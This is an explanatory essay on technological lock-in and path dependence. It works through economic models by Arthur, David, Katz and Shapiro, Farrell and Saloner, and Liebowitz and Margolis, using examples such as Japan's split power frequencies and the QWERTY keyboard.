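# Technological lock-in and the options of later generations

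## What does it mean for a technology to be locked in?

Mains electricity alternates at 50 cycles a second in Tokyo and 60 in Osaka. Historians usually trace the split to the 1890s, as *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* (2024) recounts. Tokyo's electric company installed generators from the German firm AEG in 1895, and Osaka's installed generators from the American firm General Electric two years later. Few engineers would design a national grid this way today, but no household, factory or power company in either half of the country gains by changing frequency on its own.

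Economists say a technology is locked in when no single user gains by leaving it, even if all might gain by leaving together. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur did the most to develop the modern theory, which dates from the 1980s. The theory relies on a handful of terms that people often use interchangeably, though their meanings differ.

The most basic condition for lock-in is increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes cheaper, better or more useful as more people adopt it. Many technologies work the other way. Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes costlier with use because builders take the best dam sites first. Supersonic aircraft, by contrast, improved quickly once designs had flown and engineers could learn from the flights. Falling costs alone do not prove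 increasing returns. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, persistent critics of the lock-in literature, argue that new technologies often get cheaper because of rapid technical progress rather than scale. If a rival technology would have become cheaper at the same pace with only a few users, its small number of users is not a disadvantage.

A network effect is the form of increasing returns in which each user of a technology gains because others use it too. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) divides these effects into direct and indirect ones. Telephones have a direct effect because each one becomes more useful as more people have them. Computers have an indirect effect when new buyers lead software firms to write more programs, which benefits existing owners.

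Switching costs are the burdens of moving to another technology, including retraining, new equipment and coordination. Someone who spent months learning one software package must spend time again to learn another, whether or not anyone else uses either. Switching costs therefore tie users to their own past choices, unlike network effects, which tie them to other people's. The two tend to occur together, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) treats them as joint reasons why customers, or whole markets, stay with early choices.

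Path dependence describes a process, not its end state. In such a process, the long-run outcome depends on earlier events, even after the conditions that caused them have gone. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the short paper on the typewriter keyboard that made the idea famous, says that those events may have happened long ago and may owe more to chance than to any systematic force. Arthur modeled mathematically how a run of early adoptions can affect the long-run outcome.

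Such a process may end in lock-in. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too. The side that prevails need not be the better one, and small incentives for individual drivers to switch would probably achieve nothing.

Suppose 101 firms use technology A, which is worth 10 to each firm plus 0.1 for every other firm that uses it, so each firm gets 20. Technology B is worth 12 plus the same 0.1 for every other user, and switching costs a firm 1. If all 101 firms switch together, each gets 12 + 10 − 1 = 21, which is 1 more than before. But a firm that switches alone gets 12 − 1 = 11, which is 9 less than before. So every firm stays with A, even if they all know that B is better, and a subsidy of 5 for switching would not persuade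 a firm that expects the others to stay.

Lock-in is not bad by definition. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, compares it to entry into a trapping region, which a system leaves only when an outside shock changes its circumstances. The state inside may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody there regrets. Writers on AI also use "lock-in" for the entrenchment of rulers or values, which is separate from technological lock-in. For example, a country can be stuck with its railway gauge even if its voters can replace the government at regular elections.

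### David's three conditions

David's keyboard paper attributes the lock-in of the QWERTY layout during the 1890s to three features of the typewriter trade. Economists still argue over whether he got the history right, but the three features are useful either way because each plays a different role in lock-in.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system must fit one another, so nobody can change one part alone. Touch typists work from memory of where the keys are. When this method was new, a typewriter was a good purchase only if the buyer could hire somebody who knew its layout, and training was a good investment only if employers owned matching machines. The firms that bought the machines did not own the skill, and they had little reason to pay for retraining that a typist could take to another employer. An improved keyboard was therefore worse for an office manager if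 no available typist could use it.

Interrelatedness alone would allow several layouts to coexist indefinitely, each with its own machines and typists. Increasing returns to common use, which David calls economies of scale, make that less likely. Every QWERTY machine an office bought made QWERTY training slightly more attractive to the next learner, and every trained typist made the machine slightly more attractive to the next office. Newcomers therefore had a reason to choose the more common layout whatever they thought of it, and the trade moved towards a single standard.

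The remaining condition is investment that is hard to undo, or "quasi-irreversible" in David's phrase. Increasing returns can keep users on a technology without it. In the example of the 101 firms, a firm that could switch for free would still lose 8 by switching alone. But the firms could then all switch by agreement, and the only cost would be that of organising it. Sunk investment adds the cost of the switch itself, and it also determines which part of the system changes. By the 1890s manufacturers could fit a different keyboard quite cheaply, but typists could not cheaply relearn, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option, although their machines had no mechanical need for it.

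The economic historian Douglas Puffert argues that interrelatedness and increasing returns make gradual change impractical and rapid change expensive, because so many separate parties have to move at once. He attributes the switching costs to investments that are hard to undo.

Durable equipment, such as a power station or steel mill that nobody wants to scrap, produces on its own only a weak form of lock-in, which Puffert calls trivial. Suppose an old machine costs 6 a year to run, while a modern one costs 4 a year to run and 3 a year to pay off. The owner keeps the old machine because 6 is less than 7. The lock-in ends when that machine wears out, because a new one of the same type would cost 6 a year to run plus its purchase price, so the owner buys the modern one instead.

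The most common railway gauge in the world, 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails, comes from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle in the north of England, where the engineer George Stephenson had worked before he built modern railways. None of the original equipment remains in use, but trains now run at 300 kilometres an hour on track of the same gauge. The gauge has lasted because rails and wheels wear out at different times, so whoever replaces one must match the other, and a new line nearly always matches the line it connects to. Most engineers have preferred a broader gauge, but this has made very little difference.

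The same holds for skills. People still learn QWERTY, although the typists of 1895 have all died. It also holds for light bulbs. In a country with some 4 billion sockets, GE has sold LED lamps with an Edison screw base, although the lamps share almost nothing else with Edison's bulb. In each case a rule about how parts fit together has lasted, and such a rule has no service life. A cheap connector that everything else must fit poses a bigger problem for later users than an asset that is merely expensive and long-lived.

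### Persistence is not path dependence

The effects of an event can last a very long time without being permanent. *Persistence and path dependence* (Allen and Donaldson, 2022) distinguishes long-lasting from permanent effects in a study of where people and industry locate, and the distinction also applies to technologies. Persistence means that the effects of a temporary change fade slowly. Path dependence means that a temporary change has a permanent effect because it sends the economy towards a different steady state, a condition that reproduces itself from one period to the next.

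Let s be the share of two towns' combined population that lives in the first. Next year's share depends on this year's, so s(t+1) = f(s(t)), and a steady state is any share for which f(s) = s. Suppose the only steady state is 50 per cent, and the gap between the actual share and 50 per cent shrinks each year by 1 per cent of its remaining size. If a fire cuts the first town's share to 30 per cent, the gap is 20 points at first, about 7 points after a century and about 1 point after three centuries. The fire's effect would be detectable in the data for generations, although it would be fading the whole time.

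Now suppose there are two stable steady states, at 30 and 70 per cent, with a tipping point at 50. If a fire reduces the town's share from 70 to 55, the share climbs back to 70, so the fire has no lasting effect. If the fire reduces it ten points further, to 45, the share keeps falling to 30 and stays there long after the residents have rebuilt every house.

Path dependence thus requires more than one stable steady state, and a long-lasting effect in the records does not prove that more than one exists. The evidence is hard to interpret because the same forces produce both slowly fading shocks and true path dependence. In Allen and Donaldson's model, shocks fade more slowly the more people gain from living where others live now or lived before, and once that gain is large enough, several steady states become possible. Even a century of data may therefore not be enough to tell the two apart.

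The distinction between persistence and lock-in matters for deciding what to do, though it may be small comfort to somebody who lives through the hundred years a technology takes to fade. A fleet of ageing power stations merely persists and will eventually be replaced if people wait, but a railway gauge is locked in, so somebody has to organise and pay for the change.

### Three claims that people run together

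People who say that the world is "stuck" with a technology may be making any of three claims: that early events rather than merit explain why it prevailed, that it is worse than some alternative, or that a known and feasible arrangement could have avoided the worse outcome or could still correct it at a net gain. The third claim is called remediable inefficiency. Each claim needs its own evidence, but an argument for one is very often presented as if it had established the others.

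An outcome can be path dependent without being inefficient. Chance may well decide which side of the road an island's drivers use, but if both sides are equally good, nobody is worse off. Inefficiency can also arise without path dependence. A factory that pollutes a river because it pays nothing for the damage is a textbook market failure, and it doesn't require any accident of early adoption. David states the general result in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. David (2005) later reserved the term "QWERTY-effects" for cases where decentralised markets do settle on an inferior outcome.

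Japan's grid is a harder and more instructive case. There is little doubt that its split between two frequencies began with the purchases of the 1890s. The split is worse than a single frequency, but by less than one might guess. Japanese electricity is among the most reliable in the world, and in ordinary years few people notice the split. They did notice after the earthquake of March 2011, when Tokyo had ten days of rolling blackouts while the west of the country had power to spare, because the converters between the two zones could carry only a little of it. Kyodo News' *Unifying Japan's power frequencies would cost 10 trillion yen* (2012) reported the energy agency's estimate of the cost of power suppliers' equipment if 60 hertz became the national standard, an idea the agency called unrealistic.

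So the first two claims hold, but by the agency's reckoning the third fails. It may have held at an earlier date, though. In 1923 Matsunaga Yasuzaemon, the head of a large Japanese utility, published a book that urged the country to settle on one frequency. Neither region was uniform yet. In 1922, 83 per cent of Tokyo's power ran at 50 hertz and 87 per cent of the Osaka-Nagoya region's ran at 60. Electricity generation then grew by 27 per cent a year for the rest of the decade, government policy on frequency was inconsistent, and much of the new machinery presumably made unification more expensive. *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* objects, with some justice, that an account that jumps from 1895 to the present leaves all of this out. The early purchases explain why there was a split, but not why nobody closed it while it was still fairly small.

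The invented firms show why the third claim matters. If the cost of changing over rises from 1 to 3, a joint move to B yields each firm 12 + 10 − 3 = 19, against 20 for staying. The firms are then right to stay, even though each would have 22 if they had started with B. Liebowitz and Margolis, who sort path dependence into three degrees by roughly this test, hold that only a remediable loss would count as a market failure. David replies that the cost of changing over may have been avoidable at the outset, and that economists who ignore this accept the loss without counting it.

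Both positions are reasonable, for people in different situations. Someone deciding whether to rebuild an existing grid should consider little besides remediability. Someone about to build a grid should consider more than that, because they can still avoid the costs of reversing the choice later.

The people who build a technology are often not the people who would pay to reverse it. When users adopt a technology in sequence, the preferences of early adopters count for more than those of later ones, which Klemperer calls "excess early power." He points out that there was always a chance in the 1800s that someone would devise a better keyboard, and it is not clear what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. Early and late users also cannot simply strike a bargain because, as David notes, coordinating with people who do not yet exist is a different problem from coordinating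 with those who do.

The AI buildout (the construction of chips, data centres, power supply, software and automated industry for and by AI) raises this problem on a far larger scale, and far faster, than typewriters or railways did. It could quickly produce enormous wealth, most of it in whatever technical form leads when construction starts. Will that wealth remain usable for purposes that people settle on only later?

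## How can early adoption decide which technology later users get?

An early lead can decide which technology everyone later gets, but only under certain conditions. Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that where several firms compete and each gains by growing, the market goes to whichever firm first gets a good start. His theory did not predict which firm that would be. As the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* recounts, Brian Arthur addressed this with a mathematical model that follows the market one choice at a time and lets small chance events push it one way or the other. The *Economic Journal* published his paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, in 1989. Economists had tended to assume that markets choose the best technology, and Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* credits Arthur's article with showing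 that this holds only under certain conditions.

### Two kinds of adopter in random order

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People keep their old machine until it breaks, then have to choose A or B at once and stay with it. They come in two kinds, which Arthur labels R and S. R-agents naturally prefer A and S-agents prefer B, but both kinds also gain from every earlier adoption of whatever they choose. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

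| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, b_S is larger than a_S, and r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds. Everyone picks the higher payoff on the day they arrive. An S-agent therefore gives up B for A when

a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B, which rearranges to n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

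By the same reasoning, an R-agent chooses B over A when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. The required lead is the strength of the agent's preference divided by the gain per adoption, regardless of the total number of adopters.

Puffert illustrates Arthur's formulas with numbers of his own. The preferred technology starts at 10, the other starts at 8, and both rise by 1 for every ten adoptions:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
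|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-agent choosing A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| R-agent choosing B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-agent choosing A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| S-agent choosing B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

An S-agent's preference for B is worth 2 and each earlier adoption is worth 0.1, so S-agents choose A only once its lead exceeds 2/0.1 = 20. Suppose 80 people have chosen A and 59 have chosen B. An S-agent who arrives now gets 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 5.9 = 15.9 from B, and so chooses A despite preferring B. That lengthens A's lead, which gives the next S-agent even more reason to choose A, and nobody chooses B again.

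Before that point, each R-agent adds one to A's lead and each S-agent takes one away. If the two kinds are equally common, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption. When the lead is d, its square next becomes either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by 1 per adoption on average. Lock-in comes at a lead of 21, whose square is 441, so it takes 441 adoptions on average, though it can take as few as 21. This assumes that anyone who is indifferent keeps to their own preference.

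A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (x + 21)/42, which is one half at the start and two thirds once A is 7 ahead. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a step-by-step treatment of the same model, prints this fraction the wrong way round, but its formula for cases where one kind of adopter is more common is correct. A wins about 70 per cent of the time if 51 per cent of arrivals are R-agents, and more than 98 per cent of the time if 55 per cent are. With these payoffs, luck decides the outcome only when demand is close to evenly split.

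Chance matters more when increasing returns are stronger. If each adoption adds 1 instead of 0.1, a lead of 3 is enough for lock-in, which takes only 9 adoptions on average when the two kinds of agent are equally common. With 55 per cent R-agents, A's chance of winning falls from over 98 per cent to about 65 per cent, because lock-in happens after too few adoptions for the R-agents' majority to have much effect.

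### Why luck averages out under other returns

If r and s are zero, payoffs never change, so R-agents always choose A and S-agents always choose B. After 10,000 adoptions, one technology will typically lead by about 100, which puts A's market share only half a percentage point away from 50%. Early luck still counts toward the lead, but its effect on market share shrinks as more agents adopt.

Under diminishing returns, later adopters correct an early lead. If a technology's payoff falls by 1 for every ten adoptions, then once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even R-agents, who naturally prefer A, will choose B, as will every S-agent. A's lead can therefore never pass 21, which after 10,000 adoptions would put its market share about a tenth of a percentage point above half.

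Technologies can also share a market because their users' circumstances differ. Arthur gives the example of two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, which coexisted into the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades. Mills had access to different grades, so some had good reason to stay with the mule.

### A better technology that nobody reaches

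Neither technology in the first table is better than the other. R-agents are happier if A wins and S-agents are happier if B does. To show that a market can settle on a worse technology, Arthur used a different table, in which all adopters are alike:

| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
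| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

Technology A initially yields 10 to an adopter and technology B yields 4, but B improves three times as fast with each adoption. After 30 adoptions each, the two would be level, and B would yield more from then on. But the first adopter chooses A, which raises its yield to 10.1, so the next adopter chooses A as well. After 90 adoptions, A yields 19 and B still yields 4, because nobody has used it.

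If a hundred adopters all choose A, they get 1,495 in total. If they all chose B, they would get 1,885. Only later adopters lose out, since each of the first thirty would do worse under B. With fewer than 61 adopters in total, A would be the better choice for the group, so whether the early adopters made a mistake depends on how many people adopt after them.

The example assumes that people look only at today's payoff and that neither A nor B is a sponsored technology, meaning one with an owner who can profit from promoting it. Liebowitz and Margolis object that adopters often have more foresight, and that an owner of B would have good reason to sell it cheaply at first.

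### Arthur's four properties

Arthur concludes that choice under increasing returns is unpredictable, inflexible, dependent on small events and potentially inefficient. The two numerical tables show that some of these properties can hold without the others, though people often cite them together.

In the first table, an observer who knows every payoff, and knows that R-agents and S-agents are equally common, can predict that one technology will take the whole market but not which one. Under constant or diminishing returns, the same observer could forecast market shares more and more accurately as the market grew. In the second table, the winner is predictable because A always wins.

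Arthur defines "small events" as whatever the observer's model leaves out, so they need not be random in any deep sense. Here they are the dates on which people's old machines break. The same 100 R-agents and 100 S-agents, with the same tastes, all end up with A if 21 R-agents happen to come first, and all end up with B if 21 S-agents do.

If engines improve with use, the fact that petrol cars are better than steam cars today doesn't show that they were better when manufacturers chose them. Arthur suggests that petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of the steam cars of the day and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a modern steam car need weigh no more than a conventional one and might use no more fuel. This evidence is at best suggestive,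 because a design study can miss problems that appear only when people build and drive the car, and Arthur himself advises caution about such engineering claims.

Arthur calls an outcome inflexible if a small change in payoffs doesn't change what people choose. In both tables, a small subsidy for B doesn't change anyone's choice once A is well ahead. A large enough subsidy works, but it costs more the longer the government waits. In the second table, a government that acted before anyone had chosen would have to pay the first twenty adopters a total of just over 63. B would then match the 10 that A offered and need no more subsidy. If the government waited until ninety people had chosen A, it would have to pay fifty adopters a total of just over 382.

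Arthur therefore advises governments that clearly favour one technology to intervene in its favour at the outset. He concedes, citing the controversy over solar subsidies, that this is when they know least about what each technology will eventually be worth. If a government instead wants to keep a balance between two technologies, such as road and rail, small subsidies will not revive the one that has fallen behind, while large ones may drive out the other.

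Inefficiency does not depend on chance, because the adopters in the second table end up with the worse technology whatever order they arrive in.

These results also hold with more than two technologies, and Arthur expects similar results if every adopter is different, although the sharp threshold would then become gradual. They do not hold if learning stops early. If the gains in the first table stopped after fifteen adoptions, they would never add more than 1.5, which is less than the 2 that an S-agent's preference is worth, so both technologies would survive. How long a technology keeps improving with use therefore matters as much as how fast it improves. In his 1983 paper, Arthur left it to later empirical work to establish whether the model describes any part of the real economy.

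### When adopters have to guess what others will do

In Arthur's model, adopters care only about what others have already chosen. People who buy a telephone or a games console also care about what others will choose later, so they have to guess. According to the 1989 article, rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. If people believe that one technology will prevail, even on weak evidence, they may adopt it for that reason and so cause it to prevail.

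In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) model a market in which buyers form expectations about how many people will use each firm's product before firms decide how much to sell. Each buyer will pay some basic amount plus an amount that rises with the expected number of users. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which the expectations turn out to be correct, and find that there can be several.

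In a hypothetical market, two firms sell identical but incompatible products that cost nothing to make. The keenest buyer would pay 6 for a product that nobody else used, and the price has to fall by 1 for each additional sale by either firm. If buyers expect a product to have y users, they will pay 4√y more for it. The price a firm can charge is therefore 6 + 4√y minus the two firms' total sales.

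Suppose everyone expects the first firm to have nine users and its rival to have none. The first firm can charge 6 + 12 − 9 = 9 for each of nine units, and no other quantity would earn it more. The rival faces a price of 6 + 0 − 9 = −3, so it would have to pay people to take its product, and it stays out. The expectations prove correct, but they would also have proved correct if everyone had expected the rival to dominate instead. In a third outcome, people expect the firms to be equal, and each sells about five units. Costs, products and tastes are the same in all three outcomes, so one firm may dominate only because buyers expected it to.

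If the two products worked together, buyers would care about the total number of users across both. Only one outcome would be possible, with the firms selling about fourteen units between them. Buyers would be better off, but a previously dominant firm's profit would fall from 81 to about 49. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, while small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

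Whether a dominant firm can block compatibility depends on how other firms try to achieve it. A common standard requires every firm's agreement, so the dominant firm can veto it. But a single firm may be able to create a gateway technology, an adapter or converter that lets incompatible systems work together. In the 1960s, for example, the computer maker Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's.

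### Moving too late and moving too soon

Expectations also matter when people already share an old technology and a better one appears. Suppose two firms use the same old system. Each firm's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Other firm stays | Other firm moves |
|---|---|---|
| This firm stays | 5 | 3 |
| This firm moves | 2 | 7 |

If both firms moved, each would get 7 instead of 5. But a firm that moves alone gets 2. If it thinks the other will move with probability q, it expects 2 + 5q from moving and 5 − 2q from staying, so it moves only if q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If each firm puts the chance at 40 per cent, both will stay. Economists call it excess inertia when users stay with a technology although all would gain by moving.

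The outcome depends a good deal on whether the firms have to decide at the same time. If one firm can move first and knows the other's payoffs, it will expect the other to follow, because the other would then prefer 7 to 3. Klemperer notes that, in theory, adopters who choose strictly in turn reach the efficient outcome if it is best for all of them. He adds that adopters could sign contracts that bind each one to move only if the others do, but such contracts seem uncommon.

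Transitions are usually gradual, and the first to switch bear most of the burden. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) traces excess inertia to this. Suppose a bank opens this year and an insurer opens next year. The old system is worth 5 a year to each of them, while the new one is worth 2 a year to a lone user and 7 a year to each once both have it. Over two years the bank would get at most 2 + 7 = 9 from the new system and 10 from the old, so it picks the old one. The insurer would then be alone on the new system, so it picks the old one too. Together they get 15, when they could have had 16. If the bank had chosen the new system, the insurer would have gained 2, more than enough to make up the bank's loss of 1, but the insurer did not yet exist when the bank chose and so could not offer to compensate it.

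Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite error, excess momentum, in which users move to a new technology too soon. This harms users who cannot leave the old one. Suppose a factory is tied to an old system, and a newcomer has to choose between that system and a new one. If the newcomer joins the old system, each gets a benefit of 5. If it picks the new one, it gets 6 and the factory gets 3. The newcomer picks the new system because it gains 1, although the factory loses 2.

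Neither slow nor rapid adoption of a new technology is in itself evidence of a problem. Firms can influence adoption in either direction. Farrell and Saloner show that a temporary price cut on the old technology can keep a new one out permanently, because it enlarges the old technology's installed base at the critical moment. Announcing a new product before it is ready can have the reverse effect, presumably because some buyers wait for it instead of joining the old network. Whether such tactics do good or harm depends on which technology is better, which firms have no particular reason to consider when they use them.

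Early adopters can have too much influence over which technology later users get, a problem known as excess early power. Klemperer points out that this can happen even if switching technologies later is no harder than it should be.

### Technologies of unknown merit

The models so far assume that adopters know how much they would gain from each technology today, but with a new technology, often nobody knows. In a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan, people can learn how good a technology is only by using it, and use also improves it. Each trial of the leading technology makes it better and makes people surer of what it can do. Both effects favour choosing it again, so people stop experimenting with the others, possibly before anyone has found out how good they were. Cowan and Gunby later used theory of this kind in *Sprayed to Death* (1996) to explain the dominance of chemical pest control.

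Even a user with no one to coordinate with can face a version of this problem. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) models one person who gets better at a technology by learning how it behaves, but only up to a limit. Long-run growth therefore requires repeated switches to better technologies, and the person loses some of their acquired skill with each switch. Kudinova's *Exploration, Exploitation, Amelioration* (2023) lets the user invest in repairing a bad technology while still learning how good it was to begin with. In the standard model without such investment, a run of failures steadily lowers the user's opinion of the technology. When the user can invest in repairs, that opinion can rise or fall, but the user can still get stuck.

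An invented example shows how quickly the case for experimenting can disappear. Technology A initially gives its user a benefit of 10. Technology B has a 30 per cent chance of initially giving 14 and a 70 per cent chance of giving only 4, and one trial reveals which. Each use of a technology raises its benefit to the next user by 1. Trying B gives an average benefit of 7, less than A's 10, so nobody who cares only about their own benefit will try it.

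A planner who cared about all users might have someone try B. If B turns out to be good, every later user gains 4. If it turns out to be bad, every later user loses 1, because A has been used one time fewer. Each later user therefore gains an average of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, while the person who tries B has an expected loss of 3, so the trial is worthwhile if more than six people will come afterwards.

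Now suppose that two people have already used A, so its payoff is 12. A good B would be better by only 2, and a trial would change each later user's payoff by an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1. From then on, even the planner would leave B untested, however many users were still to come, despite the 30 per cent chance that B is the better technology.

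## Do foresight and profit prevent bad lock-in?

If a hundred people would do better with technology B than with technology A, somebody could make money by getting them to adopt B. Liebowitz and Margolis built the best-known critique of lock-in on this observation in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but argue that people who foresee a bad outcome will usually find a way to profit from preventing it. In their view, Arthur's adopters end up with the worse technology only because his model leaves such people out.

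### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which we can illustrate with hypothetical versions of video recorder buyers' choice of VHS over Betamax. In the first degree, the two formats are equally good, so the choice may be arbitrary, but nobody loses by it. In the second, Betamax turns out to be better, but nobody could have known that when people were choosing. Buyers may regret the outcome, but they made no mistake given what they knew. In the third, somebody had enough information at the time to see that Betamax was better, and a feasible arrangement would have got people to choose it, but they ended up with VHS anyway. The third degree also covers a case in which everyone would gain by switching today, even after paying all the costs, but nobody switches.

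Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree, remediable inefficiency, as a market failure. They take their test from economists such as Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, who hold that a critic of a market must name a particular remedy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. Suppose the only way to pick the better video format was to find out the plans of every future owner of a video recorder, and that this would have cost more than it was worth. On this view, the market did not fail, because there was no feasible alternative.

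If nobody knows that B is better, failing to choose it is at most a second-degree error, not a remediable one. If everybody knows, Liebowitz and Margolis expect people to choose B. A remediable error therefore requires that most adopters know little beyond their own immediate payoff, while at least one person knows more and fails to profit from it. That person could buy the rights to B cheaply, because the price would reflect everyone else's ignorance, then organise the move to B and keep part of the gain. Liebowitz and Margolis consider it unlikely that nobody would do this.

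One of Liebowitz and Margolis's own examples suggests that remediable errors may be more common than this. They put Robin Cowan's model in the third degree because a planner who took every user into account would pay for more trials. Yet nobody in the model knows how good a technology is until people have tried it, which sounds like the second degree. The classification then depends on whether somebody could have found out how good the technology was at a reasonable cost, which is much harder to establish than what people knew at the time.

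Liebowitz and Margolis are less receptive when the research never took place. Arthur had suggested that electric cars might have been the wiser choice around 1900, since a century of work on batteries might have made them better than petrol cars. They call this argument "hypothetical path dependence" and object that nobody can refute it, because nobody can know what the research would have found. The objection is fair as a point about proof, but any loss would be just as large whether or not anyone could prove it.

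### Arthur's table with adopters who can see ahead

In Arthur's second table, the payoff from adopting A starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions, while the payoff from B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Every adopter chooses A, although a hundred adopters would get more in total from B. Liebowitz and Margolis ask what the adopters would do if they could see the whole table, and the answer depends on how one reads the table.

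On one reading, everyone's payoff depends on how many people eventually join, as with telephones. Ninety users would get 19 each from A or 31 each from B. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if everyone knows this, and knows that ninety people will adopt, all of them will choose B. Nobody would then gain by leaving B, but if everyone had chosen A, nobody would gain by leaving A either, because a lone user of B gets only about 4. For everyone to choose B, people therefore have to know these payoffs and expect one another to act on them, which is easier if they choose in turn than if they all choose at once.

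On the other reading, which Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis was the one he intended, a person's payoff depends only on how many people adopted earlier. Foresight alone then doesn't help B, because the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B whatever anybody does later, and has no reason to give up 6 to benefit later adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that people who could see the table would prefer to wait, since later adopters do better with either technology. They add that if everyone waits, nobody adopts anything. Arthur's adopters cannot wait, because their old machines have broken. But whether or not people can wait, B will get started only if somebody compensates the first adopters.

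### An owner who pays people to start

Liebowitz and Margolis use the market for land to show how an owner can profit by influencing early choices. Suppose firms are choosing between two towns, and each firm gains from having others nearby. Someone who owns all the land in one town can offer the first firms cheap long leases, build roads for them or pay them to come, and then recover the money from the higher rents that later firms will pay. The owner of a patented technology can do the same by selling it below cost at first.

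Suppose that in Arthur's table B has an owner, A has none, and payoffs rise a little with every adoption. Like a government that subsidises B from the outset, the owner has to pay the first twenty adopters a total of 63 before B can match A. The owner can then start to charge, and it breaks even with the forty-first adopter and is 885 ahead after the hundredth.

So profit can lead to the adoption of the better technology, but users may not benefit. If the owner of B charges as much as people will pay, each of the hundred adopters is left with 10, or 1,000 in total. If they had all chosen A, which nobody owns, they would have had 1,495. The total gain is larger with B, but the owner takes all of the increase and some of what users would have had with A.

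If A also has an owner, the two owners can bid against each other. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with a hundred adopters, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on inducements and B's owner up to 2,090. The figure for B should be 1,750. They explain in a footnote that they treat the payoffs as steps, so that the first ten adopters of a technology all get the same amount, the next ten get the next amount, and so on. B's ten steps run from 4 to 31, which gives 1,750. Reaching 2,090 requires an eleventh step of 34, which means counting 110 adopters of B against 100 of A. They also write that B becomes the better choice after fifty adoptions, but on these steps the two totals are not equal until seventy, when each is 910.

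B's owner can still outbid A's after these corrections, but by a smaller margin. Liebowitz and Margolis stress that B's owner could win even if it captured a smaller share of the gains than A's owner. If A's owner captured everything, B's owner would need to capture 83 per cent of the value B created, rather than the 69 per cent calculated from the printed figure.

An owner, like a government, also has to spend more if it arrives late. If ninety people have already chosen an unowned A, B's owner has to spend about 382 instead of 63, and needs 101 customers instead of 41 to break even. Profit is therefore a much better safeguard before a technology has a lead than afterwards.

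Firms do use this strategy. Weyl and White, in *Let the Right “One” Win*, observe that platforms often postpone much of their revenue until users have joined. They argue that this greatly reduces the risk of inefficient lock-in but makes users more likely to end up scattered across too many platforms.

But a sponsor promotes the technology it owns, so a technology with an owner gets subsidies even if one without an owner is better. Farrell and Klemperer add that keeping products incompatible is often more profitable than making them work together, especially for a dominant firm, so firms probably choose incompatibility too often. Many standards also have no owner. AEG and General Electric could charge for generators in Japan, but neither could charge every later user of electricity for the benefit of a single national frequency, so neither had much reason to pay for one.

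### What David and Puffert reply

David thinks that the critics define bad lock-in too narrowly, counting only cases where everyone could be better off after paying all the costs of a change. Rational people would be unlikely to leave things as they are for long in such cases, he writes, so these must be "as scarce as hens' teeth". Their scarcity then follows from the definition and is no evidence that markets choose well.

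David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, finds the same circularity in an argument by the economist Deirdre McCloskey. She had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists has not found it profitable to switch to a better keyboard, if one exists. David answers that her question tests only whether a firm would gain by changing now, given everything that has already happened. A different history might still have left everyone better off.

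The charge of circularity is partly unfair to Liebowitz and Margolis. Their third degree includes errors that people could have avoided at the time, even if they would now cost too much to correct. The deeper disagreement is over the burden of proof. Liebowitz and Margolis want a documented case of a remediable error, and say that nobody has produced one. David replies that when a market has network effects or strong learning effects, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the outcome was good, so anyone who thinks it was should show it. Both claims are hard to prove, because doing so requires working out what would have happened if a different technology had been adopted.

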